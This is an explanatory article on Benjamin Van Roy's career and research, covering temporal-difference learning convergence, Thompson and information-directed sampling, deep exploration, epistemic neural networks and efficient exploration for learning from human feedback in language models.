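# Benjamin Van Roy: career and research in reinforcement learning and AI alignment

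## Training at MIT, early companies and the analysis of temporal-difference learning

Benjamin Van Roy is a professor at Stanford University who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. He joined Stanford in 1998 and later founded the Efficient Agent Team at DeepMind, Google's AI company. In his Stanford web biography, he now describes his subject as reinforcement learning and alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour match what people want.

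Van Roy earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1993, then a master's in 1995 and a doctorate in 1998, both in electrical engineering and computer science. John Tsitsiklis, a control theorist at MIT, supervised his doctorate and co-wrote most of the papers that came out of it.

At MIT, Van Roy won the George C. Newton Award for the best undergraduate laboratory project in electrical engineering. He later won the Morris J. Levin Award for his presentation of his master's thesis, *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, and the George M. Sprowls Award for his doctoral dissertation, *Learning and value function approximation in complex decision processes* (1998).

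### Unica, Morgan Stanley and Enuvis

Van Roy worked in industry for most of his time as a graduate student. He was on the founding team of Unica, a Massachusetts software company that IBM later bought, and worked there from 1993 to 1997, according to the author note in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *Optimal Stopping of Markov Processes* (1999). He wrote two books on pattern recognition with Unica colleagues, and he took part in a study of warehouse ordering that used the methods of his thesis.

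According to his web page, Van Roy was also an early member of Process Driven Trading, a group at the bank Morgan Stanley that is now the independent firm PDT Partners. PDT Partners says the group began in 1993, when the mathematician Pete Muller pitched the idea to the bank. The 1999 author note lists Van Roy in Morgan Stanley's Equity Derivatives Group in the summer of 1997.

The third company was Enuvis, which he co-founded after moving to Stanford. Zonebourse's investor-data page *Benjamin van Roy*, which is not a strong source, dates the founding to July 2000 and lists him as vice president of research and development. Enuvis worked on satellite positioning in places where the signal is weak or bounces off buildings. *Algorithms for GPS operation indoors and downtown* (2002), by Agarwal, Basch, Beckmann and colleagues, describes algorithms for this problem; Van Roy and Tsitsiklis were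 among its fifteen authors. The chip company SiRF agreed to buy Enuvis for an undisclosed sum in February 2003, according to Satellite Today's *SiRF To Acquire Wireless Company* (2003). SiRF wanted the technology for locating phones inside buildings and in dense city centres.

### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the latest step was. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each possible next state, and the rewards. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

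A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Its value function gives the total future reward that the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy. Value and immediate reward can differ greatly. For example, a chess player who sacrifices a queen gets no immediate reward but may reach a position of very high value. Most models also discount future rewards by a factor α, between 0 and 1, per step. With α = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

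The same terms apply to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between a model's outputs, a second network learns from those choices to score outputs, and developers train the model with the scores as its reward. RLHF is one of the main tools of alignment, and Van Roy began working on it some twenty-five years after the work described next.

### Why large problems need approximate values

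When an MDP has a few thousand states, a computer can store each state's value in a table and calculate the values by dynamic programming, the classical method for such problems. Realistic problems are far larger. A Tetris board has 200 squares, each full or empty, which allows up to 2²⁰⁰ configurations, or roughly 10⁶⁰. No computer can store a value for every configuration, and no agent will visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

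Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, an article that shares its title with the master's thesis, took the route of describing each state by a few features. For Tetris these could be the height of the pile and the number of holes in it. The approximate value of a state x is then a weighted sum of its K features:

V(x) ≈ w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x), or φ(x)·w for short.

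The agent now has to learn K weights instead of 10⁶⁰ values. Ordinary curve fitting will not find them because it needs examples of states paired with their true future costs under good control, and nobody has such examples before knowing how to control the system. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy remark that watching a badly run system reveals little about how desirable a state would be in a well-run one.

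### The temporal-difference update

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, partly avoids this difficulty by learning from the agent's own predictions. Suppose the agent values its current state at 10, then takes a step, receives a reward of 1 and values the new state at 12. With α = 0.9, the new estimate for the first state is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, which is 1.8 higher than the original prediction. The agent adjusts its weights slightly to reduce this difference, called the temporal difference.

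The general algorithm, TD(λ), also corrects predictions made at earlier states. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy wrote the algorithm in terms of costs; with rewards it has the same form. After each move from state xₜ to xₜ₊₁ with reward Rₜ, the agent computes

- the temporal difference, δₜ = Rₜ + α φ(xₜ₊₁)·wₜ − φ(xₜ)·wₜ
- the eligibility vector, zₜ = αλ zₜ₋₁ + φ(xₜ), which starts from zero
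- the new weights, wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + γₜ δₜ zₜ

Here γₜ is a step size. The eligibility vector is a weighted sum of the features of the states visited so far, with less weight on older states. At λ = 0 it includes only the current state's features, and at λ = 1 the weights shrink only by the discount factor at each step.

Temporal-difference learning is easy to program, but it is much less obvious whether its predictions converge, because each one moves towards a target that depends on the same weights. By the mid-1990s, researchers had proved convergence for predictions stored in a table and had some partial results for predictions computed from features. They had also found several examples in which variants of the method diverged.

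### The convergence theorem

In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997), Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD(λ) with linear features converges with probability one for every λ from 0 to 1. This was the first such result for the case that matters in practice, where there are fewer weights than states. Leonid Gurvits independently proved convergence for processes that eventually stop at about the same time.

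The theorem concerns an agent that follows one fixed policy, so that the MDP reduces to a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. For a finite number of states it has these conditions:

- The chain can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. It then has a unique long-run distribution π, the fraction of time that it spends in each state. (The authors note that the second requirement only simplifies the exposition.)
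- No feature is a weighted sum of the others.
- The step sizes are positive, never increase and do not depend on the data. Their sum is infinite, so the weights can travel as far as they need to, and the sum of their squares is finite, so the noise dies out.
- The states come from one continuous run of the chain.

Infinite state spaces also require limits on how fast costs and features can grow and how slowly the chain can approach its long-run behaviour.

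Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analyzed the average TD step as a look-ahead followed by a projection. The look-ahead replaces each value with the expected reward over the coming steps plus the discounted old prediction. The projection then takes the result to the nearest function that the features can express. They measured distance by the squared difference at each state, weighted by π. The look-ahead multiplies the distance between any two value functions by at most α, and the projection never increases it. The combined operation therefore has exactly one fixed point, and the average TD step moves the weights towards it.

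This works because errors are weighted by π, the long-run distribution of states under the policy. If the current state follows that distribution, so does the next one, so averaging over next states cannot increase the weighted size of an error. No other weighting guarantees this. Since π is usually not known in advance, the practical way to sample from it is to run the system under the policy and use the states in the order they occur.

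The 1996 article contained an example of divergence. Sutton pointed out to Van Roy and his co-author that the example would no longer diverge if the states came from an actual run. In their acknowledgements, they credit this remark with starting them on the work.

### How far off the answer can be

Convergence alone would be small comfort if the weights converged to something useless. Let B be the smallest weighted error that any choice of weights could achieve, and E the error of the values that TD(λ) reaches. The theorem states that

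E ≤ B × (1 − λα) / (1 − α).

The argument takes two lines. The look-ahead shrinks distances by the factor κ = α(1 − λ)/(1 − λα), so TD's answer lies within κE of the best approximation. The triangle inequality then gives E ≤ B + κE, and solving for E produces the formula. A footnote in the paper credits V. Papavassiliou with a tighter version, which replaces the triangle inequality by Pythagoras' theorem and divides by the square root of (1 − α)(1 + α − 2λα) instead of by 1 − α. For α = 0.9 the two bounds come to:

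| λ | Factor in the theorem | Factor in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the features can express the true value function exactly, B is zero and TD(λ) finds it for any λ. Otherwise the bound is lower for higher λ, and at λ = 1 the method reaches the best approximation available. However, the short conference version of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, cites experiments going back to Sutton's in which lower values of λ often learned much faster, and it leaves the reason as an open question. The factor is also only an upper limit, and the gap between 10 and 2.29 in the first row is a reason not to read it as a prediction.

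### Two ways to diverge

The 1997 paper also proves a converse. For essentially any way of sampling states that ignores how the system moves, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a chain and a feature for which TD(0) sends the weight to infinity. A two-state example loosely based on their proof shows why. No step earns a reward, so both states have a true value of zero. The single feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the approximate values are w and 2w, where w is the weight. From either state, the next state is the second with probability 0.99.

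With α = 0.9 and w = 1, the discounted prediction for the next state averages 1.79. This is between the current predictions for the two states, 1 and 2, so updates from the first state raise w and updates from the second lower it. An agent that follows the chain spends 99% of its time in the second state, so its average update is −0.41 times the step size, which moves w towards the right answer. If an agent samples both states equally often, its average update is +0.19 times the step size. This update grows in proportion to w, so w keeps moving away from the right answer.

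The other example uses the proper sampling but a nonlinear approximator. It has three states, no costs and one adjustable parameter, and as the parameter grows, the three approximate values trace an outward spiral. Each look-ahead shrinks and rotates the values, but the point on the spiral nearest to the rotated target lies further out than before, so the parameter and the values both diverge. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called this example "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks could fail in the same way.

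Later researchers addressed both problems by changing the algorithm. From 2008 on, Sutton, Hamid Maei, Csaba Szepesvári and colleagues developed gradient TD methods, which use gradient descent on a fixed error function. With linear features, these methods converge even when the states come from a policy other than the one being evaluated, but they require a second set of weights. An extension covers smooth nonlinear approximators but guarantees only a local solution. Another line of work sought to avoid shrinking step sizes. *Improved temporal difference methods with linear function approximation* presents a method that converges without them and was substantially faster than TD(λ) in the paper's experiments.

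### From accurate values to good decisions

An agent uses value estimates to choose actions, but estimates with small errors can still lead to a bad choice. Weaver and Baxter (1999) argued in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* that what matters for the policy is the order in which the agent ranks the states. For example, if two states are worth 10 and 11, estimates of 10.6 and 10.4 lead to the wrong choice even though both are close. Estimates of 0 and 50 are much less accurate but lead to the right choice.

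Van Roy later gave a partial answer in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* (2006), which covers only a simple kind of approximation where every state in a group gets the same value. The paper bounds how much performance the resulting policy loses, and the bounds favour weighting states by how often the policy visits them, as TD does. Van Roy is still cautious about the general claim. In *Research*, an overview of his work, he writes that when TD learning converges, it "seems to" arrive at values that lead to effective decisions.

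A larger gap is that the 1997 theorem assumes a fixed policy, whereas an agent that is learning to act keeps changing its policy as its estimates improve. If the policy settles, the theorem applies again, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy noted that in some examples the policy never settles.

In *A Neuro-Dynamic Programming Approach to Retailer Inventory Management* (1997), a study from the Unica years, Van Roy, Bertsekas and colleagues simulated a retailer that must decide each day how much stock to order and where to send it. They began with one warehouse and one store, a problem with only three state variables, and their algorithms did far worse than a standard rule that tops stock up to a set level. TD learning matched the rule once they added exploration, which means choosing some actions to gain information as well as immediate reward.

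On a harder problem with ten stores and 33 state variables, TD learning with exploration and 24 hand-chosen features cut costs by about ten percent compared with the same kind of rule. It did about as well on a problem with 46 variables. Both problems were simplified simulations, and the rule had to use one stock level for all the stores. Replacing the linear features with a neural network did not improve the results. Neither did more exploration, although the method had failed with none and succeeded with a small amount.

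## Stanford career and research on exploration with Russo, Osband, Wen and Lu

The inventory study showed that exploration mattered, but Van Roy and his colleagues had no theory of how much to explore or where. Much of his later work at Stanford supplies such a theory, which he developed with four younger researchers, Daniel Russo, Ian Osband, Zheng Wen and Xiuyuan Lu.

### Posts and honours

Van Roy is a professor of electrical engineering and of management science and engineering, with a courtesy appointment in computer science. His web biography also lists Stanford's Institute for Computational and Mathematical Engineering and mentions dozens of doctoral graduates. Since 2012, his students have run the Stanford Reinforcement Learning Forum, a series of talks.

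Van Roy has received a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty. He has also won two Stanford teaching prizes, the Tau Beta Pi Award for Excellence in Undergraduate Teaching and his department's Graduate Teaching Award. He became a fellow of INFORMS, the main professional society for operations research (the mathematics of decisions such as stock, prices and routes), in 2015, and of the engineering society IEEE in 2019. According to his Stanford profile, he has held visiting professorships at the University of Karlsruhe, Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, the National University of Singapore and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen.

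In 2022 he won INFORMS's Frederick W. Lanchester Prize. According to Stanford University's *Benjamin Van Roy awarded the INFORMS 2022 Lanchester Prize* (2022), the prize goes each year to the best contribution to operations research and the management sciences published in English. Van Roy's INFORMS page names the four papers that won it:

- *Learning to Optimize via Posterior Sampling* (2014)
- *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2016)
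- *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2018)
- *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2018)

The citation credits them with "a unifying view of a broad set of these problems". Russo co-wrote all four papers, and INFORMS's *Daniel Russo* lists him as a winner for them.

### The four collaborators

Russo was Van Roy's doctoral student from 2011 to 2015. His curriculum vitae, *Daniel Russo* (Russo, 2024), lists a year at Microsoft Research, a year at Northwestern University and a post at Columbia Business School from 2017. He was an associate professor there in July 2024 and also consulted for Spotify.

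Osband also earned his doctorate under Van Roy, and joined DeepMind in London in 2016. He writes in *About me* that his thesis, *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, came second for the national Dantzig dissertation award. The podcast TalkRL later introduced him as a research scientist at OpenAI, but he was back at Google DeepMind by March 2026. In *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026), he thanks Van Roy for detailed feedback on drafts.

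Osband (2026) gives the same affiliation in his October paper *Planning to Learn*, where he argues that the value of a training step depends on how much training remains. A rule based on this idea raised accuracy on the ImageNet image-recognition test by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points over the standard method at a constant learning rate, although he tuned one setting on the test data.

Wen received a Stanford doctorate in 2013, according to *Zheng Wen 0002*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp that also links him to DeepMind. Van Roy's *Publications* lists their joint papers from 2011 on, the first about oil production. An editorial page of the journal TMLR, from 2025 or later, lists Wen at OpenAI. Lu was at Stanford at the time of Lu and Van Roy's *Ensemble Sampling* (2017), and the two were still publishing together in 2024.

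### A choice between two headlines

The simplest exploration problem is the bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In each round the agent picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs, and sees only the payoff of the option it picked. There are no changing states to plan for, so each choice affects later rounds only through what the agent learns from it. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward the agent loses by not picking the best option in every round.

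Suppose a news site has two headlines for the same story. Headline A has drawn 60 clicks from 100 readers, and headline B has drawn 1 click from 3. A site that always shows the headline with the better record will show A forever. If B's true click rate is 70%, the site loses about ten clicks per hundred readers and never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. It could instead show a random headline to, say, one reader in ten. That would eventually reveal that B is better, but the site would keep showing some readers the worse headline long after the data had made the difference clear.

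### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a better rule in 1933, in a paper about medical trials. It works like this:

1. Start with a prior, a probability distribution over how good each option might be.
2. Draw one possible set of payoffs at random from current beliefs.
3. Take the option that is best in that draw.
4. Observe the payoff, update the beliefs by Bayes' rule and return to step 2.

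Under this rule, the agent picks each option with the same probability it assigns to that option being the best. With a uniform prior on both click rates, the data above give B a 19% chance of being the better headline, so the next reader sees B with probability 19%. If that reader sees B, a click raises B's chance to 32% and no click lowers it to 9%. Exploration therefore fades as the agent becomes more certain, and nobody has to set a schedule for it.

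The main alternative is optimism. An optimistic algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound for each option, meaning a payoff that the option is unlikely to exceed, and takes the option with the highest bound. In *Learning to Optimize via Posterior Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy connected the two methods with a short argument. Let f(a) be the true average payoff of option a, A\* the best option, A the option that Thompson sampling takes, and U(a) any upper bound calculated from past data. Given those data, A and A\* have the same probability distribution, so U(A) and U(A\*) have the same expected value. It follows that

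E[f(A\*) − f(A)] = E[f(A\*) − U(A\*)] + E[U(A) − f(A)].

The left side is the expected regret of one round. On the right, the first term is zero or negative whenever the bound holds. The second term is the gap between the bound and the true value of the option taken, which shrinks as the agent gathers data on that option. Since Thompson sampling never calculates U, the argument works for the best U anyone can devise. An optimistic algorithm must use the bound its designer chose, and good bounds are hard to construct for complicated problems.

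### The information ratio

Their 2016 paper analyzed the same algorithm using information theory, and this analysis shaped much of Van Roy's later work. The paper measures uncertainty about which option is best by entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the options, where p is the probability that an option is best. Ten equally likely options have an entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.303. If the agent already knows the best option, the entropy is zero. The information gained in a round is the expected fall in this entropy.

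Russo and Van Roy then defined the information ratio for a round:

Γ = (expected regret)² / (expected information about the best option).

A low ratio means that the agent either loses little or learns a lot. If the ratio Γ never exceeds some number G, a bound on total regret follows.

- In round t, let gₜ be the expected information. The definition of Γ gives an expected regret of at most √(G × gₜ).
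- By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these terms over T rounds is at most √(G × T × total information).
- The agent cannot remove more uncertainty than it had at the start, so the total information is at most H, the initial entropy of the best option.

Expected regret over T rounds is therefore at most √(G × H × T).

For Thompson sampling with K options and rewards between 0 and 1, G can be K/2. Let p(a) be the probability that option a is best, which is also the probability that the agent takes it. Let d(a) be the rise in a's expected payoff if the agent learned that a is best. The expected regret of the round is then the sum of p(a)d(a). By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that links information to differences in averages, the expected information is at least twice the sum of p(a)²d(a)². By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the squared regret is at most K times the sum of p(a)²d(a)²,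 so the squared regret divided by the expected information is at most K/2.

With 10 options, a uniform prior and 1,000 rounds, the bound is √(5 × 2.303 × 1,000), or about 107, so the agent gives up at most 0.107 per round on average. Over 100,000 rounds, the bound grows to 1,073, or about 0.011 per round.

Earlier bounds mostly ignored what the agent knew beforehand, but in this one prior knowledge lowers H. If the agent starts out 90% sure of one option and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other nine, H falls to 0.545 and the bound to 52.

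When each option's average payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, trying one option also teaches the agent about the others, so G falls from K/2 to d/2. With 1,000 options and 1,000 rounds, the general bound can reach 1,858, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1,000. With five features, the bound is at most 131.

The entropy term becomes a problem when there are very many options, since it can grow without limit even if most of them are nearly identical. Shi Dong and Van Roy replaced it with the information needed to find a nearly optimal option in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018). Russo and Van Roy changed the algorithm itself in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2022), so that it looks for a good enough option when the best would take too long to find.

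### Information-directed sampling

Thompson sampling only takes options that might be the best, but sometimes the most useful option to try is one the agent knows isn't the best.

*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) illustrates this with a problem that one can picture as ten numbered boxes. One box pays 1 every time and the others pay nothing. An eleventh option pays 1/(2n), where n is the number of the winning box, so trying it once would reveal n. But it never pays more than a half, so it is never the best option and Thompson sampling never takes it. Thompson sampling instead opens the boxes one by one and finds an average of 4.5 empty ones before the winner.

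Information-directed sampling picks its action, or its mix of actions, to make the information ratio as small as possible. In the first round the numbers are:

| Choice | Expected regret | Information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open any box | 0.900 | 0.325 | 2.49 |
| Take the eleventh option | 0.854 | 2.303 | 0.32 |

The algorithm chooses the eleventh option, computes n and opens the right box from then on, for a total regret of 0.854. With 1,000 boxes, Thompson sampling would have an average regret of 499.5, while information-directed sampling would still have less than 1. An optimistic algorithm does no better than Thompson sampling here because the eleventh option never has the highest upper bound.

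Because information-directed sampling minimizes the ratio, its ratio is never higher than Thompson sampling's would be with the same beliefs. The regret bound above therefore applies to it too. Russo and Van Roy also proved that information-directed sampling never needs to randomize among more than two actions at a time.

The box example is deliberately extreme, but the abstract for RL Seminar's *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2020), a talk on the paper, also reports state-of-the-art simulation results on three standard kinds of bandit. The drawback of information-directed sampling is that it takes more computation than Thompson sampling, because it has to estimate how much information each action would provide, while Thompson sampling needs one random draw per round. Van Roy's research overview seems about right in recommending information-directed sampling for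 problems with "complex information structures".

### Rewards that lie many steps away

In an MDP, the agent may have to take a long series of unrewarding actions before it learns anything. For example, if a reward lies 30 steps down a corridor and one wrong turn ends the attempt, an agent that picks left or right at random will reach it about once in a billion (2³⁰) attempts. This agent lacks what Osband, Van Roy and their colleagues call deep exploration, the ability to plan several steps ahead to gain information.

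Wen and Van Roy solved a special case in *Efficient Exploration and Value Function Generalization in Deterministic Systems* (2013). Their algorithm acts as if the true values were the most favourable ones consistent with what it has observed. If the true value function is a weighted sum of 20 features, the algorithm acts suboptimally in at most 20 episodes, regardless of the number of states. The guarantee does not cover systems with randomness or features that can only approximate the true values.

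For systems with randomness, Osband, Russo and Van Roy used Thompson sampling in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013). At the start of each episode, their agent draws one complete MDP from its beliefs, calculates the best policy for it and follows that policy until the episode ends. In later tests, Osband writes, this method "dramatically outperforms" a leading optimistic algorithm. But drawing and solving a complete MDP is infeasible for a problem as large as Tetris.

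Randomized value functions avoid this by sampling a value function directly. In the version Osband, Van Roy and Wen published in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2016), the agent adds random noise to the rewards in its past data before each episode. It fits a value function to the altered data, working backwards from the last step, and then chooses the actions with the highest values under that function for the whole episode.

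Where the agent has plenty of data, the noise averages out and the fitted values are accurate, but where it has little, they vary widely from one episode to the next. Eventually the agent assigns a very high value to an unexplored region and heads towards it. It can do so from far away because the value of each state includes the values of the states that follow, so noise at the end of the corridor also affects the estimated value at the entrance.

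Osband, Charles Blundell, Alexander Pritzel and Van Roy tested the idea with neural networks in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016). DQN, DeepMind's algorithm for learning Atari games from the screen, explores by occasionally taking random actions. The bootstrapped version trains several value estimates from different random starting points and follows one for each episode.

One experiment used a chain of N states. The agent starts next to the left end, which gives a reward of 0.001 per step, while the right end gives 1. An episode lasts N + 9 steps, and the highest possible total reward is 10. The researchers ran each algorithm for 2,000 episodes with three random seeds, and counted it as successful once it had completed 100 episodes with that total.

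They calculated that an agent without deep exploration needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average for a chain of N states, or about 550 billion episodes for 50 states. Only bootstrapped DQN performed well as the chain got longer; a variant that switched to a new estimate at every step, instead of every episode, did not. This comparison is the most informative part of the experiment because both versions had the same kind of estimates and differed in whether the agent stuck to a plan. On Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human scores about 30% faster on average than the original DQN.

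### Ensembles in place of exact beliefs

Thompson sampling needs a random draw from the agent's current beliefs, but nobody can calculate those beliefs exactly for a neural network with millions of weights. Lu and Van Roy proposed approximating them with an ensemble, a modest number of models trained side by side. Each model starts from its own random draw from the prior and learns from the same observations with its own random noise added. In each round, the agent picks a model at random and takes the best action according to that model.

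A small example shows why added noise can represent beliefs. Suppose an unknown payoff has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent observes it once as 2, with normal noise of variance 1. Bayes' rule gives a belief with mean 1 and variance ½. Now suppose a model starts from a random draw x from the prior and is fitted to 2 + w, where w is fresh normal noise of variance 1. Its estimate is the average, (x + 2 + w)/2, which also has mean 1 and variance ½, so it is an exact draw from the correct belief.

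The match is exact only for linear models with normal noise. Even then, the agent reuses the same few models, whereas Thompson sampling draws a new one every time, and this proved hard to analyze. Lu and Van Roy offered a theoretical basis in 2017, but Chao Qin, Wen, Lu and Van Roy described their *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) as the first rigorous regret analysis. It covered linear bandits and required an ensemble that grows with the number of rounds.

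David Janz, Alexander Litvak and Csaba Szepesvári objected that an ensemble of that size defeats the purpose. In *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023), they proved that a much smaller ensemble is enough, with a size of roughly the number of features times the logarithm of the number of rounds. Ensemble size still matters with large networks, since thirty models take about thirty times as much training as one. Van Roy's later epistemic neural networks represent the same kind of uncertainty with less computation.

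### If the prior is wrong

The information-ratio bounds hold on average over problems drawn from the prior. A critic can object that the agent faces only one problem, and the prior may be a poor guide to it. In the headline example, an editor whose prior rules out click rates above 50% for B will never discover that B's rate is 70%.

A moderately inaccurate prior does limited damage. If no problem is more than twice as likely as it is under the prior, expected regret is at most twice the bound, or about 215 instead of 107 in the example with ten options. This guarantee doesn't hold if the prior gives the truth no weight. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy, Abbas Kazerouni, Osband and Wen therefore treat the prior as something to choose carefully, using past data where possible. They simulated advertisements with average click rates of about 2% or less and found that a uniform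 prior, under which a 50% rate is as likely as any other, led to more regret than a realistic one.

Some guarantees also hold without averaging over a prior. In 2013, Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal proved that Thompson sampling with a uniform prior has low regret on click-or-no-click bandits, whatever the true click rates are. Russo's *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) gives the same kind of guarantee for randomized value functions, but only in MDPs small enough for a table of values. For neural networks, the evidence for these methods is still mostly experimental.

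## The Efficient Agent Team at DeepMind and learning from less human feedback

Much of the experimental evidence on exploration with large networks comes from the Efficient Agent Team. Van Roy founded the team at DeepMind in Mountain View, California, to develop reinforcement learning that needs less data. He calls it "DeepMind's first US-based research team" but gives no founding date. DeepMind had already set up a group in Mountain View in late 2016 to work more closely with Google, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind opens first international artificial intelligence lab in Canada*. If that was a separate group, Van Roy's claim is correct only if it was not a research team.

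The team existed by 2021, when *Epistemic Neural Networks* listed it as the affiliation of Osband, Wen, Lu, Van Roy, Seyed Mohammad Asghari, Vikranth Dwaracherla and Morteza Ibrahimi. All of them except Asghari had published together on exploration in 2020, so the team may be older. By March 2026, Chris Chute, Mehdi Jafarnia and Victor Minden were also publishing under its name.

Van Roy says that Google products, which he does not name, use the team's technology to adapt large language models to human feedback. Reducing the amount of feedback needed is useful because in RLHF a person must read and compare two responses to produce each data point.

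### Ignorance and chance

To choose useful questions, an agent has to distinguish ignorance from chance. On TalkRL, Osband explained the difference with two coins. Coin A is fair. Coin B always lands the same way, but the player doesn't know which way. The player would give either coin a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip.

Suppose the player has 100 flips, picks a coin each time, and wins $1 for heads and loses $1 for tails. Flipping only coin A earns nothing on average. A better plan is to flip B once, then keep flipping it if it lands heads and switch to A if it lands tails. The player ends up with $100 or loses about $1, for an average profit of $49.50. An agent that stores only "50%" for each coin cannot find this plan.

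Conventional neural networks have the same limitation. Osband and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts whether a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. If it gives each answer 50%, people may be evenly split, or the network may have seen too little data. The difference appears in a joint prediction, which covers several answers at once. If people are evenly split, each of the four possible combinations of two people's answers has a probability of 25%. If everyone would agree but the network doesn't know on which answer, "both rabbit" and "both duck" each have a probability of 50%.

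An epistemic neural network can express this difference because it has an extra input z, the epistemic index, which is a random draw from a fixed distribution. If the output changes with z, more data could settle the question. If it stays at 50% for every z, the uncertainty is due to chance. To predict two answers jointly, the network multiplies their probabilities for each z and then averages over z:

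P(y₁, y₂) = average over z of p(y₁ | x₁, z) × p(y₂ | x₂, z).

Osband and colleagues proved that a network can predict single answers well and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing. Accurate joint predictions, which cover several answers together, lead to nearly optimal decisions.

An ensemble is one kind of epistemic neural network, with z as the number of the member to use. The team's cheaper design was the epinet, a small network attached to an ordinary one:

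f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z).

Here μ(x) is the large network's usual output, φ(x) stands for features from inside it, such as its last hidden layer, and σ is the epinet. The epinet has a fixed random part, which makes the outputs vary with z before training, and a trainable part, which learns to correct them where there is data. The large network runs only once per input, however many values of z the agent tries. Training the epinet doesn't change the large network's features, so developers can add one to a model that is already trained.

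On the ImageNet test, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, though it had fewer parameters in total than two networks from the ensemble. Adding the epinet hardly changed the network's accuracy on single images.

### First experiments with language models

The same researchers applied epinets to Thompson sampling in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), focusing on simple networks. The agent samples a value of z instead of a complete model of the world.

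Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, then tried to reduce the number of human choices needed to improve a language model. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses, and an algorithm selected two for comparison. They tested four ways of selecting them:

- Passive exploration takes two responses at random, the usual practice in RLHF.
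- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair whose outcome the reward model is most unsure about for lack of data.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward models and takes the favourite response of each.

To represent uncertainty, the team used an ensemble of ten small networks that took Gemini Nano's last layer as input. Double Thompson sampling performed best. About 3,000 choices were enough for it to reach the level that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax started well but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept requesting feedback on responses that earlier choices had shown to be poor.

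The experiment did not change the language model, Gemini Nano, which wrote 100 responses per prompt. The learned reward model picked the best one. The preference feedback came from a simulator based on the larger Gemini Pro, and the simulator's choices matched real human choices about 75% of the time.

### One round of training in the 2026 algorithm

In March 2026 the team published an algorithm that also trains the language model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) describes a loop that updates both the language model and the reward model after every 64 choices.

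The reward model gives each response Y a score r(Y). The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a person chooses Y over Y′:

P(Y over Y′) = exp(r(Y)) / [exp(r(Y)) + exp(r(Y′))].

Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first response a 73% chance, and so do scores of 7 and 6.

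A round of training works like this:

1. The algorithm takes 64 prompts, and the current language model writes 16 responses to each.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of responses to a prompt, 100 ensemble members predict the probability that a person would choose the first. The algorithm selects the pair on which their predictions have the highest variance.
3. A person, or in these experiments a simulator, chooses between the two responses.
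4. The algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices more probable. It then trains each ensemble member on the same choices.
5. The algorithm adjusts the language model, using the reward model's predictions as the training signal.

The ensemble members are small networks that share one large network, and they add well under 5% to its nine billion parameters. As in the epinet, each member combines a fixed random part with a trainable part.

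The selection rule in step 2 uses the distinction between ignorance and chance. If all 100 members predict 0.5, the variance is zero. The two responses are about equally good, so the choice between them would be random and the reward model would learn nothing from it. If half the members predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.16. Only this second pair is worth asking about, because the choice will show which half is wrong.

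One of the paper's examples is a prompt to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." The ensemble had not yet learned from any choices, so its random starting networks were enough to separate a difference in meaning from a difference in wording.

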